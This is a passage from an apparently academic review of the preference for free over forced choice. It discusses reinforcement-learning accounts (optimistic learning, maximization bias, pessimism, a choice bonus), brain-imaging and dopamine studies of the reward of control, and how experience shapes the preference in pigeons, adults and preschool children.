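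To find the average error, suppose the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, with the same true mean m and standard deviation s. The higher of the two is their average plus half the gap between them:

max(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

The average of the first term is m. The difference Q₁ − Q₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s√2, so its average absolute value is s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π. Half of that is s/√π, or about 0.56s. So the free square is worth about m + 0.56s to the learner, even though neither image is worth more than m.

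With about 25 trials on each of two images that pay half the time, s is about 0.1 and the free square's value is too high by about 0.06. More experience can shrink this error if the learner averages over many trials rather than just recent ones. Real learners can also differ from the formula because they avoid an image after a bad run and don't learn that its estimate is too low.

The error almost disappears when one free image is clearly better. If the images give a reward 75% and 25% of the time and s is still 0.1, the worse image almost never has the higher estimate, so the learner nearly always uses the better image's estimate, which is right on average.

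### Giving weight to the worst outcome

A learner can also consider the worst available action. The roboticist Chris Gaskett proposed a rule in 2003 that replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a mixture:

β × (value of the best next action) + (1 − β) × (value of the worst next action).

When β is 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. Lower values make the learner more pessimistic, as if it might end up taking the worst action. Suppose β is 0.8 and the free images are rewarded 75% and 25% of the time. The free square's value is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The forced square keeps its full value of 0.75 because it has only one action. The learner therefore avoids the free square, even if it would never press the worse image.

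Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw showed in 2020 that this rule can produce anything from a preference for choice to an aversion to it, as Munuera and colleagues describe. When two images are equally good, noise makes the higher estimate too high by 0.56s on average and the lower one too low by the same amount. The mixture therefore has an average error of (2β − 1) × 0.56s. For an optimist, with β above one half, the error is positive and can make choice attractive, while for a pessimist, with β below one half, it is negative and can make choice unattractive.

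A pessimist who also gets a bonus for free choice would prefer to choose freely when the images are about equally good, but would prefer a forced choice when one of the free images is much worse. If the gap between the best and worst images is d, the free square's advantage is ρ − (1 − β)d. With ρ at 0.13 and β at 0.8, the advantage disappears when d reaches 0.65.

### Comparing the rules with people's choices

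The table shows how much more the free square would be worth than the forced square under each rule after long training, in units of one reward. It covers the three main blocks of the first experiment by Munuera and colleagues, where the best free image was always rewarded as often as the forced one. The parameter values are only illustrative.

| Rule | All images pay 50% | Free images pay 75% and 25% | Free images pay 100% and 0% |
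|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster learning from gains (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | +0.25 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Higher of two noisy estimates (s = 0.1 when rewards vary) | +0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of best and worst (β = 0.8, no noise) | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Same mixture plus a bonus of 0.13 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.07 |

The volunteers' preference for the free square was about equally strong in all three blocks. Only the bonus predicts a steady preference, although a group average can hide people who follow different rules.

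Munuera and colleagues therefore fitted models to each volunteer separately. They compared three ways of valuing the next stage: Q-learning, the mixture of best and worst, and SARSA, which uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next. Each came with or without a bonus and with or without a tendency to repeat first-stage picks. The learning rate and the amount of randomness in people's choices could each be shared between the two stages or set separately, which made 48 models in total. For each volunteer, the researchers selected the model that best balanced a close fit with few adjustable parameters.

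For 33 of the 41 volunteers who preferred free choice overall, the best-fitting model included a bonus. The mixture of best and worst gave the best fit for 16 of the 58 volunteers, and for 14 of those 16 the model also included a bonus. So pessimism explains why some people avoided choice when one image was bad, but most of these pessimists also had some reason to like choice. In the second experiment, only five of 36 people were pessimists by this measure. That may be an underestimate because the gap between the free images stayed the same throughout.

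Volunteers with a larger estimated bonus tended to prefer free choice more, with a correlation of 0.37. This only weakly supports the model, because the researchers estimated the bonus from the same choices. Learning rates for the second stage, randomness and the tendency to repeat picks were not reliably related to the preference.

None of the 48 models had different learning rates for gains and losses. The separate learning rates were for the two stages of a trial. The comparison therefore shows that optimism or pessimism about the next stage isn't enough to explain the behavior of most people who prefer choice, but it doesn't show that a bonus explains the preference better than amplified learning does.

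### When the reward is certain

The block with a guaranteed reward separately tests amplified learning. Once people have learned that an image always gives a reward, there are no surprises left to amplify, so the free and forced images should have the same value. Maximization bias should disappear too, because the rewards don't vary and the other free image never gives one. The volunteers still picked the free square about two times in three.

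Amplified learning could still be consistent with this test's result if the values had not yet settled. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and a volunteer has 24 rewarded trials of each kind. With a learning rate of 0.3 after free choices, the free image reaches 1 − 0.7²⁴, or almost exactly 1. With a rate of 0.1 after forced choices, the forced image reaches 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 0.92. This small difference could make the free square more attractive at the start of the test.

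But the lead should shrink as the test continues. Another 16 forced trials, about as many as volunteers chose on average in this block, would bring the forced image to 0.985. Munuera and colleagues found no decline in the preference during the block. Unfinished learning can't easily explain that, though it may have contributed early on.

Maximization bias is hard to reconcile with the results from the 75% block, where the free images were easy to tell apart. It predicts a preference mainly when the free images are equally good, but the preference in the block with equally good images was no stronger overall and was weaker at the start. Both mechanisms could still add to the preference when rewards are uncertain, but neither can explain all of it.

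### Why a bonus and biased learning look alike

In an experiment with only one reward probability, a bonus for free choice and amplified learning from gains can make identical predictions. An image that pays half the time settles at a value around 0.75 if gains count three times as much as losses. It also settles there if gains and losses count equally and each free choice adds 0.25. The final values alone are therefore not enough to tell which rule produced them.

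Chambon and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. Munuera and colleagues report that a model that changed the outcomes of free choices reproduced the results that had seemed to require different learning rates. Munuera and colleagues used a bonus partly for this reason, and partly because unequal learning rates would have required many more adjustable parameters to cover both stages and both kinds of trial.

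Varying the chance of reward can separate the two rules, because the bonus stays the same while the effect of biased learning shrinks as reward becomes certain. People's beliefs about the chance of reward can also help. For biased learning to explain why volunteers valued a 75% free image as much as an 88% forced one, gains would have to count about 2.4 times as much as losses. The volunteers should then have overestimated how often the free image was rewarded, but they slightly underestimated it. Munuera and colleagues also found that estimates for free and forced images did not differ reliably in accuracy.

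A bonus fits those ratings better, because a person can enjoy a free choice more without thinking it is rewarded more often. But biased learning could also fit the ratings if people remember how often an image was rewarded separately from the value that guides their choices, and the bias distorts only that value.

### Coming to like what one has chosen

Post-choice revaluation is an older explanation that doesn't depend on rewards. Choosing between two equally attractive things means giving one up, which can cause an uncomfortable conflict that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. People may resolve it by deciding that the thing they chose was better. Since this happens only after people decide for themselves, it would raise the value of the free images but not the forced one.

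Munuera and colleagues reply that revaluation seems to occur only after a close decision. Choosing an image that always gives a reward over one that never does creates no conflict, but volunteers still preferred the free square in that block. When all the images gave rewards equally often, revaluation could have added to the preference, but the preference was no stronger than in the other blocks.

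The reply depends on earlier evidence that people revalue options only after a close decision. If they also do so after easy choices, they might come to like even the guaranteed image more because they picked it. Cockburn and colleagues' results count somewhat against this broader dissonance explanation, because dissonance gives people no obvious reason to value only the characters that usually win more highly.

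### By-products and assumptions

Amplified learning, maximization bias and post-choice revaluation would each produce a preference for free choice as a by-product, even in a person who did not value choice at the outset. In amplified learning, the preference comes from a mechanism that assigns credit for rewards. In maximization bias, it comes from relying on the higher of two uncertain estimates, and in post-choice revaluation, from settling a conflict after a decision.

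Adding a bonus for choosing assumes that people value free choice. The bonus is easy to apply to questionnaires about imaginary outcomes, which involve no learning, but it explains less because adjusting its size lets a model fit almost any steady preference for choice. Gaskett's rule likewise assumes a particular weight on the worst outcome for each person. It can explain why a person avoids choice, but without noisy estimates or a bonus, it can't explain why anyone prefers choice.

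The bonus model's success also doesn't show where the bonus comes from. Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice may have become rewarding in itself because it was especially useful in the environments where the learning system evolved. But people could also prefer free choice because years of useful choices have taught them to expect more from it, and the fitted value of ρ would look the same in both cases.

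## What brain studies show about the reward of control

A free-choice bonus is a small extra reward that comes from having the chance to choose. If people value choice in this way, a cue that a choice is coming should affect the brain much like a cue that money is coming. Researchers have looked for this response mainly in the striatum, especially its lower part, the ventral striatum. Dopamine cells send many of their signals there, and the region becomes more active when people expect money or food.

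Most of the human experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen and doesn't measure dopamine. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood over several seconds, so a scan shows activity late and blurs together events that happen close in time.

### Cues that promise a choice

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, scanned 18 people, ten of them women, with a median age of 21. One kind of cue meant the participant would pick between two options, and another meant a computer would pick. Participants could expect to win the same amount of money either way, and their picks did not affect the outcomes, so choosing gave them no financial advantage.

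Participants in *The Inherent Reward of Choice* said they liked the choice cues more than the other cues. Their ventral striatum was also more active when they expected a choice than when they did not. Leotti and Delgado interpreted this as a response to the prospect of choosing, since it came before anyone had picked an option or won anything. However, as Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, the task did not clearly separate the cue from the reward that followed. The measured response to the cue could therefore include some of the response to winning.

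Participants may also have expected to win more when they chose. According to Medical Xpress' *Decisions, decisions, decisions* (2011), they tended to think they controlled the outcomes when they could choose, although they didn't. Suppose every option wins half the time, but someone believes that their own picks win 57% of the time, as the people who guessed between shapes in London did. That person would expect 14% more money after a choice cue than after a no-choice cue. They would like the choice cue better, and their striatum would respond to it more, even if they cared only about winning.

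The sample was also small. With 18 people, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. Smaller effects reach statistical significance mainly when chance makes them look larger than they are, so the true response to choice cues may be weaker than it appeared in the first experiment.

Leotti and Delgado (2014), in *The value of exercising control over monetary gains and losses*, then added trials on which participants could lose money. When participants could gain money, they again liked the choice cues more, and the ventral striatum again responded more to those cues. When they could lose money, neither the ratings nor the brain activity differed between the two cues. Participants who did prefer to choose on loss trials tended to show a stronger striatal response to the choice cues.

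In a second experiment, participants could lose money but not win any. This time they liked the choice cues more, and the ventral striatum again responded more strongly to them. Leotti and Delgado conclude that the experience of choice depends on context. A fixed bonus for choosing can't easily explain this, because it would add the same amount to every free choice whether or not other trials offered gains. The brain results also don't match behaviour in the London study, where people refused to delegate decisions about losses as often as decisions about gains. However, the tasks differed, and the London participants never saw the results of individual decisions.

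### Earnings and mood

Romaniuk and colleagues adapted the same task for 122 healthy adults with a median age of 62. They added a delay of varying length between picking a card and seeing the result, which makes it easier to separate the brain's response to the cue from its response to the reward. Choice cues again produced more activity than no-choice cues in the striatum, and also in the insula, the cingulate cortex and part of the right frontal lobe. The paper's summary gives the location of the striatal response as the ventral striatum, but its detailed results list the putamen, the outer part of the striatum. Afterwards, 93% of participants said they preferred the trials on which they chose.

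But in this version, participants earned more points when they could choose. In the original task both cards had the same chance of a reward, whereas here a yellow card gave 100 points 80% of the time and a blue card did so 20% of the time. Romaniuk and colleagues made this change to give participants something to learn. To keep earnings similar, on forced trials the computer copied each participant's picks from three trials earlier, but the median participant still earned only 62% as many points on forced trials as on free ones. For someone with the median total of 3,500 points, that is about 65 points per free trial and 41 per forced trial. A choice cue therefore predicted more points, and an ordinary reward response would have looked the same as a response to choice.

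The analysis controlled for each person's difference in earnings. This adjusts for some participants gaining more from choosing than others, but it may not remove an advantage that most of the group shared.

The response to choice cues in the left putamen was weaker in people with more symptoms of depression. On average, a symptom score one standard deviation higher went with a response about 0.37 standard deviations lower. None of the participants had a history of major mental illness, so this finding concerns mild symptoms. Low mood may make control less attractive, or it may dull the response to anything that predicts a reward. The experiment can't separate these explanations because earnings were unequal.

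Brain activity at the end of each trial provides weak evidence against the idea that people learn more from rewards they chose. The substantia nigra, which contains dopamine cells, and the caudate, another part of the striatum, were more active after free choices than after forced ones. If free choice mainly amplified the response to rewards, this difference should have been larger after a win than after a miss. Romaniuk and colleagues report only one region where the effect of choice depended on the outcome. It was in the right frontal lobe, and it responded most when people chose for themselves and failed to win. The evidence is weak because fMRI may be too coarse to detect a difference between wins and misses in structures as small as the substantia nigra and caudate.

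### Having more options and getting better ones

Fujiwara, Usui and colleagues (2013), in *Value of freedom to choose encoded by the human brain*, tried to separate the value of having more choice from the value of the things on offer. On each trial, participants decided between an amount of money and the chance to choose later from a stated number of everyday items. By varying the amount of money and the number of items, the researchers could work out how much money a larger choice was worth to each person.

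Larger sets have option value, but each extra item adds less than the one before. If item values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third item adds 1/12 to the average value of the best item, while a ninth adds only 1/90. Someone who pays as much for the ninth item as for the third either values the larger set for some other reason or has misjudged how much it helps. Fujiwara and colleagues found that some participants valued larger sets more than the better chance of getting a preferred item could justify.

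Activity in the middle of the striatum rose with both the value of the items and the value of the opportunity to choose. Activity in the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum was unrelated to the items' value but was higher when participants were offered more choices, particularly in those who overvalued choosing. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that the middle region represents value in general, while the dorsolateral region specifically represents the value of freedom.

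This is better evidence for a separate value of choice than the response to cues, because it takes the items' value into account. However, more items also require more looking and comparing, and a brain region that prepares for that work would respond to the number of items regardless of their value. The link with overvaluing is harder to explain this way, although people who care most about choosing may also prepare for it most.

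### Rooms that offer control

Norton and Liljeholm (2020), in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, scanned people's brains while they played a version of the casino game with slot machines. The players chose between rooms that differed in instrumental divergence and in whether they or a computer would play. Unlike the students in the first casino experiment, they played for real money, with the experimenters paying out one randomly selected round, up to $15.

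Thirty students took part, and 26 had usable scans. When the money was equal, participants were more likely to pick a room with different machines if they would play in it themselves than if they would watch. The difference was about half a standard deviation.

Norton and Liljeholm then compared a model in which people valued rooms only for money with one that added a weight for divergence. A lower score means a better fit. For choices in which at least one room offered real control, the divergence model scored 18.7 and the money-only model scored 22.3. Random guessing would score about 22.2, so the money-only model predicted these choices no better than chance. A third model, which allowed for people expecting to play the better machine once inside a room, scored 21.1.

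While participants were deciding between rooms, activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, followed the difference in value between the rooms, with control counted as part of that value. It did so only when one of the rooms offered real control. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which responds to the value of many kinds of goods, showed a similar but less certain effect. The rostrolateral result also needs some caution, because the researchers decided to test that region separately only after a whole-brain search had pointed to it.

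They list no effect in the striatum at this stage. The same scans did show the striatum responding to the value of each token when it arrived, whoever had picked the machine, so the method could detect ordinary reward there. With 26 people, the study could still have missed a small response to control. The analysis also compared two rooms, while Leotti and Delgado looked for the response to a single cue.

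Other research has linked the rostrolateral region to exploring uncertain options and working out things that aren't visible. Participants needed that kind of thinking if they were planning for changes in token values. The brain study didn't include the planning model that Liljeholm later found to fit such choices better, so its results could reflect participants calculating how useful control would be.

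### Rats and sugar water

Scientific American presented a University of Maryland experiment as evidence that choice is rewarding. In that study, *Dopamine neurons encode the better option in rats*, Roesch, Calu and Schoenbaum (2007) used electrodes to record from single cells in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain whose dopamine cells connect to the ventral striatum. They could identify the cells only as probable dopamine cells, but these recordings measure the dopamine signal much more directly than a brain scan does.

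*Impact of size and delay on neural activity* (Roesch and Bryden, 2011) describes a task in which a rat poked its nose into a port and, half a second later, smelled one of three odours. The first odour meant it had to go to the left well for sugar water, the second meant it had to go to the right well, and the third let it choose either well. In some blocks of trials, one well gave the sugar water after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds. In other blocks, the delays were equal but one well gave two or three times as much. The better well switched sides without warning after about 60 to 80 trials.

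The cells' response to a forced-choice odour depended on how good the indicated well was. Their initial response to the free-choice odour matched their response for the better well, even when the rat then went to the worse one. Scientific American inferred that being able to choose is as rewarding as getting the better drink.

The experiment did not separate the value of choosing from the value of the drink, because one well always had the better drink. A rat that smelled the free-choice odour could get that drink, so the odour had option value. The rats also never chose between free and forced trials, so the recordings don't show whether they preferred to have a choice.

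If choice had added its own reward, the free-choice odour should have produced a larger response than the odour that sent the rat to the better well. Suppose the better drink is worth 1, the worse one is worth 0.4, and the three odours are equally common. If free choice adds nothing, the rat expects (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8 before it smells anything, and the free-choice and better-well odours each produce a prediction error of 0.2. If free choice adds a bonus of 0.13, the errors are about 0.29 for the free-choice odour and 0.16 for the better-well odour. The reported responses to these two odours were similar, which is evidence against a large bonus, though noisy recordings could hide a small one.

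Q-learning predicts this match with the better well, because it values a situation by its best available action. Earlier recordings from monkeys had pointed to SARSA instead, since the dopamine response to a pair of pictures reflected the one the monkey would go on to pick. The rat result also has a simpler explanation. The rats usually took the better drink on free trials, so the third odour usually came before a good reward. Its learned value would have been high on every trial, even when the rat then chose the worse drink.

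### A theory of agency and dopamine

Brain scans and recordings can link choice to the reward system without explaining how one affects the other. In *Sense of agency and decision making*, Ashby (2026) proposes an explanation based on agency, the sense of controlling one's own actions and their consequences. According to this theory, more agency makes more dopamine cells available.

Cells in the ventral pallidum fire about 6.5 times a second on average, which inhibits dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area enough to keep roughly half of them silent at any moment. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, can inhibit the pallidum, but its cells normally fire at most once every two seconds.

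In Ashby's theory, a rise in agency excites the ventral subiculum, part of the hippocampus. The subiculum excites the accumbens, which inhibits the pallidum. The pallidum then stops inhibiting some silent dopamine cells, and they begin to fire at a slow, steady rate. When agency falls, the pallidum becomes more active and silences them again.

Reward works through a separate route. An unexpected reward excites a brainstem region called the pedunculopontine nucleus, which makes already active dopamine cells fire a burst. A disappointing outcome suppresses their firing through two other regions. Agency therefore changes how many cells can respond to an outcome. For example, if a reward adds four spikes to each active cell, it adds 200 spikes in total when 50 cells are active and 280 when more agency raises that number to 70.

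The theory predicts that agency raises the background level of dopamine and amplifies the response to both good and bad outcomes. Ashby expects agency to raise the value of gains much more than it changes the value of losses. That imbalance could make people overvalue what they choose, whereas equal amplification would not bias what they learn.

The evidence tests different parts of this chain, and the strongest tests of the brain network did not vary agency at all.

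| Claim | Evidence | Agency varied? | Dopamine cells recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ventral subiculum makes more dopamine cells active | Rats given a drug that stimulates the region | No | Yes |
| Agency makes people bet more | Gamblers who rolled the dice themselves or watched someone else roll | Yes | No |
| Agency and dopamine drugs change behaviour in similar ways | Separate studies of drugs and of agency | In the agency studies | No |

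In the rat experiment, stimulating the subiculum raised the number of active dopamine cells without making each one fire faster. Stimulating the pedunculopontine nucleus made each cell fire faster without raising the number of active cells. A computer model of Ashby's network, with 100 simulated cells in the accumbens and 100 in the pallidum, reproduced both results. This supports the pathway from the subiculum onward. The theory assumes the first step, that a sense of control excites the subiculum, and the rat experiment could not test it.

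Gamblers playing craps in a Reno casino placed more bets of every kind when they rolled the dice themselves. Rolling gave them no real control over the numbers, so the result fits an effect of perceived agency. Ashby acknowledges that the extra betting could come from greater motivation or greater willingness to take risks.

Ashby makes most of the behavioural predictions by analogy, looking for a drug that raises dopamine and changes some behaviour, then predicting that agency will change that behaviour in the same direction. A mismatch would be stronger evidence against the theory than a match would be for it, because two causes can have the same effect by different routes, as coffee and a cold shower both wake people up. *Sense of agency and addiction* extends the theory to how people become addicted, relapse and recover.

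Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict a preference for free choice when rewards are equal. Ashby ties agency to how accurately a person can predict the results of their actions. Someone who has to press a key that always gives a reward can predict the result perfectly, and so can someone who picks between two such keys. The theory therefore fits the value of control better than the value of choosing between options.

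### Control over stress

Research on stress provides strong evidence that control affects the brain, but it doesn't test whether control is rewarding. In the standard experiment, one rat can turn off an electric shock by turning a wheel, and a second rat receives the same shocks but can't stop them. Later, the second rat often fails to escape a new shock that it could easily avoid, while the first behaves much like a rat that was never shocked.

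In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman argue that passivity is the default response to prolonged stress and that animals learn control. This reverses the original explanation, which they proposed in the 1960s, that the second rat had learned it was helpless. Severe stress activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, another signalling chemical, and this activity produces the passivity and fear. When an animal can stop the shock, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect that control and inhibit those cells. The experience can also protect the animal from stress it can't control later.

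Detecting control reduces the harm that shocks cause. This gives control great instrumental value, and a rat might well learn to prefer places where it has some. But the experiment didn't test for such a preference, and the circuit it identified works by suppressing a stress response. An animal could benefit from that without finding control rewarding when there is nothing to escape from. The rat at the wheel also has only one useful action, so its advantage comes from control over the shock and doesn't require a choice between good alternatives.

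### From striatal activity to reward

Brain scans show that both rewards and choice cues activate the striatum. Concluding from this activity that choice is rewarding is called reverse inference, and the conclusion is weaker the more often the striatum becomes active for other reasons.

Suppose, using invented figures, that choice is equally likely to be rewarding or merely more engaging. Choice cues would activate the striatum in 80% of experiments if choice is rewarding and in 50% if it is only engaging. Seeing the activity would then raise the probability that choice is rewarding from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%. If engagement activated the striatum in only 10% of experiments, the same observation would raise it to 89%. The smaller increase is more realistic because the striatum is known to respond to many things besides reward.

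*Overlapping Neural Systems Represent Cognitive Effort and Reward Anticipation* reports that cues for a more effortful task activated the striatum on both sides of the brain. People usually prefer less effort, so this was probably a response to the upcoming work. Choice cues also signal work, because the participant will have to decide. In the experiment by Romaniuk and colleagues, people pressed a button on both kinds of trial and couldn't tell in advance where the cards would appear. This rules out preparation for a particular movement, but not general alertness or preparation to decide.

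The location of a response within the striatum helps a little to show whether it reflects reward or motivation. In an experiment designed so that people had to be most motivated when the reward was smallest, activity in the caudate and putamen followed motivation, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, followed the expected reward. A response in the putamen is therefore poor evidence that choice is rewarding. The ventral striatal response that Leotti and Delgado found is better evidence, but researchers still debate how much this region responds to reward and how much to anything that stands out or matters to a person.

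Liking ratings and choices strengthen the inference that the brain activity reflects reward, because arousal alone doesn't explain why people would like a cue. The most convincing results link brain activity to differences in preference. For example, people who liked choosing on loss trials had a stronger ventral striatal response. But people who want to choose may pay more attention to choice cues, and the correlation doesn't show whether the preference or the brain response came first.

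The difference between expecting a choice and making one may also matter. Cho, Smith and Delgado (2016), in *Reward Sensitivity Enhances Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Activation during Free Choice*, scanned 33 people as they chose. On free trials, participants could take either points or information, both of which helped them win money later. On forced trials, both cues offered the same thing, either points or information. Participants took 1.17 seconds to respond on each kind of trial, so the decisions were probably about equally hard.

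Cho and colleagues expected people who were more sensitive to reward to show a stronger striatal response during free choice. Instead, they found the link in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in attention and in selecting responses. This suggests that the brain handles the opportunity to choose differently from the act of choosing. However, people in the forced trials could still pick between two cues of the same kind, which would have made any effect of choice smaller.

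Fong and Feuerriegel, in *Are we ever truly free to make decisions?*, describe an experiment that found little difference in how free and forced decisions unfolded. People saw either two balloons of different colours and picked one, or a single balloon they had to take. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity, which shows changes much faster than fMRI does, and tracked a signal that builds up as a person gathers evidence for a decision. The signal reached the same peak before both kinds of response, and it rose faster when people decided faster.

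This makes it less likely that the brain has an entirely separate process for free decisions, but it isn't evidence against choice being rewarding. The signal tracks how close a person is to committing, and two decisions can form in the same way even if one is more enjoyable. The participants also couldn't choose whether to have one balloon or two, so the experiment didn't measure whether they wanted the choice.

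### Why the signal doesn't reveal its origin

Many researchers treat the striatal response as a sign that the preference evolved. Leotti told Medical Xpress that it "makes sense that we would evolve to find choice rewarding", because people who felt unable to affect their surroundings would have little reason to face a challenge. *Born to Choose* similarly argues that the need for control is a biological imperative for survival, supported by a network linking the cortex and striatum.

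Control is useful, which is a reason to expect both that evolution would favour a taste for it and that people would learn one. The location of the brain response doesn't favour either explanation, because the ventral striatum also responds reliably to money, and people have to learn what money is worth.

The recordings from rats show how a response to a cue can be learned. As the rats learned the task, their dopamine cells responded less to the sugar water and more to the odours that came before it and predicted it. Rats are not born valuing those odours. A response to a cue that promises a choice could develop in the same way, after years in which choosing brought better results.

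Cockburn and colleagues linked the preference for freely chosen items to a gene that affects dopamine's action in the striatum. This genetic evidence has the same limitation, because a gene that changes how people learn from reward will also change the values they learn.

Suppose a no-choice cue predicts a reward of 0.5, a choice cue is worth 0.63, and the two are equally common. The average expectation is 0.565, so under the learning rule the prediction error is +0.065 for the choice cue and −0.065 for the no-choice cue. The extra 0.13 could be an evolved bonus or a value retained from earlier choices that were rewarded. Either would produce the same prediction errors, and therefore the same difference in striatal activity.

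## How experience and age change the preference

If people like choosing because their choices have usually brought good results, changing those results should change how much they like choosing. Experimenters have tested this with pigeons, students and preschool children. They first gave subjects a period with only one kind of choice, or gave better or worse rewards for free choice than for forced choice. Then they made the rewards equal and measured the preference for free choice.

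### What pigeons have met recently

Ono (2004), in *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, controlled what pigeons experienced before a preference test. In one experiment, every terminal link ended with food. Before the test, the birds had only forced choice (one key per link), only free choice (two keys per link), or a combination of the two across sessions. When they could then choose between forced and free choice, their preference quickly moved toward whichever they had not experienced recently.

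In a second experiment, the terminal links ended with food only half the time, and Ono left out the combination of free and forced choice. Preferences moved in the same directions as in the first experiment, but the change didn't appear at the very start of the test sessions. A bird has to enter a link to find out what is there, and visits without food may make it slower to learn which initial key leads to the unfamiliar link.

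Ono concludes that recent experience affected preference more than the difference between free and forced choice did. This is compatible with a small preference for free choice. Let c be the effect of free choice and n the effect of a link being unfamiliar, both measured as a change in the share of pecks. A bird should shift toward the free link by c + n after a period of only forced choice, and by c − n after a period of only free choice. If c is 0.05 and n is 0.10, the bird shifts 0.15 toward the free link after forced choice and 0.05 toward the forced link after free choice. So the shift toward forced choice shows that n is larger than c, but not that c is zero.

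Catania's original pigeon experiment began with forced choice on both sides, so novelty could have strengthened the birds' first move toward free choice. But it can't easily explain why they shifted again each time free choice changed sides, because by then every session included one free and one forced link. Novelty might even have weakened those later preferences, since a bird that keeps entering the free link has less recent experience of the forced one, which would make the forced link more novel.

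In the experiment with the rarely pecked yellow key, the birds moved away from the free-choice link when the key was removed and toward it when the key came back. Both changes made that link unfamiliar, so novelty could explain the second shift but not the first.

A preference for one key position may also explain why some pigeons seem to prefer free choice. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference for spatial location* (2026) tested 11 pigeons with a procedure that Ono had used in 2000, in which every choice led to food half the time. Three birds reliably preferred free choice, seven were close to indifferent, and one preferred no choice. Two of the three that preferred free choice also strongly favoured one key position in the terminal links. They could always peck their favoured key when both were lit, but a forced link might light only the other one.

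This could explain why those two birds preferred free choice, but not why the third did. The seven birds that seemed indifferent could have had the usual small preference, which is hard to detect in a single bird. Even so, nearly every bird in Catania's experiments shifted toward free choice, while only three of 11 clearly preferred it here.

### Adults who learn that choosing pays

People can learn to prefer free choice within a single experiment. In *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez (2011) had students play a computer game of chance. On free-choice trials, students selected three numbers from a set of eight, in any order. On restricted trials, the computer selected the three numbers and the students decided only their order. Students therefore had some choice on both kinds of trial, but more on the free-choice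 trials.

Ackerlund Brandt (2013), in *An Evaluation of the Value and Conditioning of Choice as a Reinforcer*, describes the procedure in more detail. Students first completed 32 trials that exposed them to both arrangements, then chose between them on eight more. Both arrangements gave a point about half the time. Seven of the 11 students did not prefer free choice at the start. Four of them strongly preferred the restricted arrangement, and the other three picked both about equally.

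The experimenters then rewarded free choice more often for these seven students, and all of them immediately came to prefer it. For five students, the preference lasted through later sessions in which the two options again gave equal rewards. Experience clearly changed their preference, but the abstract reports that the change lasted only for the period of the experiment, so it could have faded in the following weeks.

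The experimenters also tried to reverse the preference by rewarding restricted choice more often. This didn't increase any student's preference for the restricted version. The result doesn't show that people learn to like choosing more easily than they learn to dislike it, because this training always came after the training that favoured free choice. Ackerlund Brandt points out that it might have worked if it had come first. Four of these students had strongly preferred restricted choice before any training, so people can hold that preference.

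A simpler possible explanation for the lasting preference is that the students still believed free choice paid better. In a game where either side pays about half the time, it can take many trials to notice that an advantage has gone.

In a follow-up experiment, *Effects of Differential Reinforcement and Rules With Feedback on Preference for Choice*, Karsina, Thompson and colleagues (2012) had six adults play a similar game and recorded what they believed. Free and restricted choice yielded equal points in some phases, and restricted choice yielded more in others. Four participants were given accurate rules about the chances of winning and a running count of the points they had won on each side.

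Results varied between participants, but their preferences generally matched the odds they reported better than the actual odds. Their reports were more accurate when they had the rules and the running count. A history of rewards may therefore change preference partly by changing beliefs. A student who wrongly thinks that free choice still has better odds of reward may prefer it for that reason, without having come to like choosing.

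Preference matched the relative number of points a participant won on each side during a session even more closely than it matched their beliefs. Part of this match is arithmetic, because choosing a side more often produces more wins there. If both sides give a point half the time and someone picks free choice on 30 trials out of 40, they will win about 15 points from free choice and 5 from restricted choice. Someone who counts wins without allowing for the number of attempts could take this difference as a reason to keep picking free choice, so a preference that once had a good reason could sustain itself.

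### Preschool children

If people gradually learn to like choosing, young children should like it less than adults do. Most preschool children in these experiments already preferred to choose, but a substantial minority did not.

Tiger, Hanley and Hernandez (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Value of Choice with Preschool Children*, let six children pick one of three worksheets. After answering a question on the first, a child could take any one of five identical treats. For the second, the experimenter handed over a single treat of the same kind, and for the third, the child received only praise. Five of the six children mostly picked the worksheet that let them choose a treat, but only three of them kept that preference. The sixth preferred the worksheet with the single treat.

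For the three children without a lasting preference, the experimenters then raised the number of treats on the choice plate from five to 10 and then 15. These children picked the choice worksheet more often as the number grew. Perhaps the larger selection made choosing more attractive, but a plate of 15 treats may also look like more food to a small child, even though the child will get only one.

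Schmidt, Hanley and Layer tested that explanation in 2009 by putting five identical treats on both plates. Ackerlund Brandt reports that five of six children still preferred to pick their own, and the sixth spread their picks over all three worksheets. In a second experiment, the experimenters replaced the treats with office stickers, which they expected children to like less, and all seven children preferred to choose. The number of treats on show therefore doesn't fully explain the preference.

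Ackerlund Brandt's own experiment was much larger, with 30 children between 31 and 62 months old, and a journal version appeared in 2015. In each of the 15 trials per session, the child picked one of three identical stacks of picture cards and named the picture on a card. A drawing of a hand pointing at the child meant the child would then take a treat from a plate of five identical ones. A hand pointing at the experimenter meant the experimenter would take one from a matching plate and give it to the child. The third stack earned no treat.

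Twenty children preferred to pick for themselves, and none preferred the experimenter to pick. The other ten chose the two options about equally often. These ten rarely picked the stack without treats, so they were paying attention to whether they would get food. But they may not have noticed or cared which way the hand pointed, which Ackerlund Brandt considers a substantial limitation.

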